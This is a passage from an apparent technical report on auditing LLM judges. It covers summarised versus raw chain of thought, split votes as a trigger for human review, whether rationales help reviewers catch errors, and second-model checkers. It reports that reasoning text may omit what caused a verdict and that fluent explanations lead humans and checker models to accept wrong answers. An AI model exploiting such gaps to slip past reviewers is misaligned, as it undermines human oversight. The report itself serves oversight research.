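| Claude Mythos Preview | No reasoning text unless the user requests a summary |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | A summary |
| gpt-oss, which users can run themselves | The raw chain of thought |

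Anthropic's documentation says the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought", and its *Building with extended thinking* adds that users cannot turn thinking off in Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says its models show only summaries for safety reasons, while Anthropic's *extended thinking* page says the reason is to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that gpt-oss provides its raw reasoning but OpenAI's hosted models do not.

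A summary can introduce another error into the audit. AWS's *Extended thinking* page for Claude models says that a separate model writes the summaries and that the prompt for this summariser may change. Two summaries could therefore differ even if the judge's reasoning was the same. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but an auditor looking for a brief mention of an irrelevant label cannot confirm that the summary kept it. Young's tests suggest that this matters, since models mentioned hints far more often in their thinking text than in their final answers. An auditor who needs the full text can use an open-weight judge, although even a complete chain of thought may omit what caused the verdict.

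### Split votes as a reason for human review

Galileo recommends using ChainPoll scores to find items worth reviewing. This works only to the extent that votes are more divided when the verdict is wrong, and the evidence that they are is mixed. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested how well split votes identified wrong majority verdicts on five benchmarks, using panels of different judges rather than repeated polls of one judge. The last column, calculated from the paper's error rates, shows the share of wrong verdicts a reviewer would find by checking the half of the items with the most divided votes. A random half would contain about 50 per cent.

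| Benchmark | Judges | Wrong majority verdicts | AUROC of split votes | Wrong verdicts in the more divided half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 17 | 23.0% | 0.74 | 79% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19.4% | 0.67 | 67% |
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34.3% | 0.63 | 63% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37.1% | 0.59 | 58% |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21.0% | 0.52 | 53% |

On MMLU, split votes would make human review much more efficient. On LLMEval², they were barely better than chance, although each trial had only 40 items. Polling one judge repeatedly may give a weaker signal than polling a panel, since all the polls share that judge's biases. Lail and Markham's AUROC of about 0.60 for repeated scores is near the middle of the range between the MMLU and LLMEval² results.

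A split vote may also mean that the item has no clear answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 models disagreed with people mostly on texts that also divided human annotators. One more expert label won't settle such an item, though it may show that the rubric needs revision. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) tries to separate this ambiguity from uncertainty due to the judge's lack of knowledge, so that experts can label the items where a label would help most. On a dataset of human disagreement, the method chose items better than total uncertainty did, but no better than a simple rule based on counts.

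More seriously, consistent mistakes produce unanimous votes. A judge that gives the wrong verdict on an item 95 per cent of the time will give it in all five polls 77 per cent of the time. Different judges can also share mistakes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three low-cost judges compared 2,351 pairs of responses without declaring a tie. All three contradicted the human vote on 15.8 per cent of pairs, compared with the 3.5 per cent expected if their disagreements with the human vote were independent. Each pair had only one user's vote, so in some cases the judges may have been right and the voter unusual.

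*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a similar pattern in high-confidence errors. It took 84 such errors by a decision model, a cheaper alternative to an LLM judge, and checked three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The judges made the same error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. The human raters may also have disagreed on some of these items.

Changing the prompt can expose some unanimous errors. Ba and colleagues combined the judges' token probabilities with their sensitivity to changes such as reversing the order of responses. This gave an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for split votes. In one Chatbot Arena example, all the judges chose the wrong response, but their probabilities shifted unusually far when the order was reversed. Errors that none of these changes reveal remain hidden, so people should also review a random sample of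 unanimous items. If they find no errors in a sample of 100, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate among unanimous items is below about 3 per cent.

### Whether rationales help people catch errors

Human studies of AI explanations have had mixed results, partly because only some participants could check the explanation. Most of these studies involved fact-checking or exam questions rather than judges' grades, but the reader's task was similar. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to each decide whether 20 difficult claims were true. One group saw a verdict and explanation from gpt-3.5-turbo, ChainPoll's original judge, and another saw ten Wikipedia passages.

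| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Model's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |

People with explanations took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for people with passages. Overall accuracy was almost the same (74 and 73 per cent), but people with explanations often accepted the model's mistakes. The model was right on 78 per cent of the claims, so they would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict.

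Compared with passages, explanations raised people's accuracy by 8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. The judge is likely to be wrong more often on items with split votes. If it were right on 60 per cent of them, people would be about 66 per cent accurate with explanations and 69 per cent with passages.

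Showing people arguments for both sides made them less likely to accept wrong explanations, although their overall accuracy was no better than when they were shown passages. The model wrote both arguments on request, whereas rationales from a split poll would reflect disagreement among the judge's answers. A unanimous poll would supply arguments for only one side.

Easy access to the source may reduce the danger. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people a model's verdicts on eight claims and let them open two evidence documents for each. Participants could accept the verdict or call for more research. They accepted 36 per cent of wrong verdicts when given no explanation, 39 per cent when given an explanation of the verdict and 32 per cent when given an explanation of the model's uncertainty. These differences were not statistically significant, though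 a study of this size could miss a small effect.

The explanations made participants less likely to open every document. Of those without an explanation, 83 per cent opened them all, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those with one. Some participants said they spotted errors in the model's logic by reading its explanations. An audit screen should therefore show the source passage beside the explanation, not behind a link.

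Explanations also helped in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. Accuracy was 72.5 per cent with an AI prediction and explanation, compared with 48.5 per cent with the prediction alone. When the prediction was wrong, participants still answered correctly 47.5 per cent of the time with an explanation and 27.5 per cent without one. So even with an explanation, they accepted the AI's wrong answer or made another mistake in more than half of these cases. Explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to check the argument.

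*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues found no clear effect among 19 students checking answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw a justification. With about 150 judgements in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

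More accurate models may not write rationales that are easier to check. Zhu and colleagues found that the most accurate of seven models tended to write some of the least helpful rationales for telling right answers from wrong ones. The rationales were less helpful mainly when the answer was wrong and a fluent explanation could hide the mistake.

A model may help reviewers more by pointing out a specific flaw than by arguing for an overall verdict. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found planted flaws 45 per cent of the time with a model's critiques and 27 per cent without them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that people working with a critic model wrote more complete code reviews than people alone, and made fewer false complaints than the model alone.

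A reviewer who checks only the flaws a judge reports will not learn which flaws it missed. *Counsel* (2026), a collection of human reviews of judges' critiques, includes only agent sessions in which a judge flagged at least one error. This saves time and shows how often the objections are sound, but it gives little information about how many faulty sessions the judges passed.

### Checking rationales with another model

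A second model can check rationales cheaply, but its usefulness depends on the question it is asked. In one example from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a denial. The explanation mentioned only the assets. It was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused.

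The three LLM judges rated 84 to 89 per cent of such explanations as correct, but those ratings separated useful explanations from useless ones with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. The judges did better, though unevenly, when asked whether acting on the explanation would work: the AUROC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. They were assessing other models' explanations of decisions made by fixed rules, whereas someone checking a judge's own rationale usually has no exact rules to test it against.

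A checker may also believe a rationale because it sounds plausible. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. Adding plausible explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points on average, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of this effect.

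Agreement between a checker and a human doesn't prove that the checker is independent of the original judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a human annotator with an LLM rater on 183 items and warns that such a rater may fail in the same ways as the judges it checks. For the library record, software can test whether each quotation appears in the passage. A second model can then answer the narrower question "Does the passage mention seating?" without seeing the verdict or the rationales. People still need to check a sample of the rationales that the second model approves, because any errors it misses will be among them.
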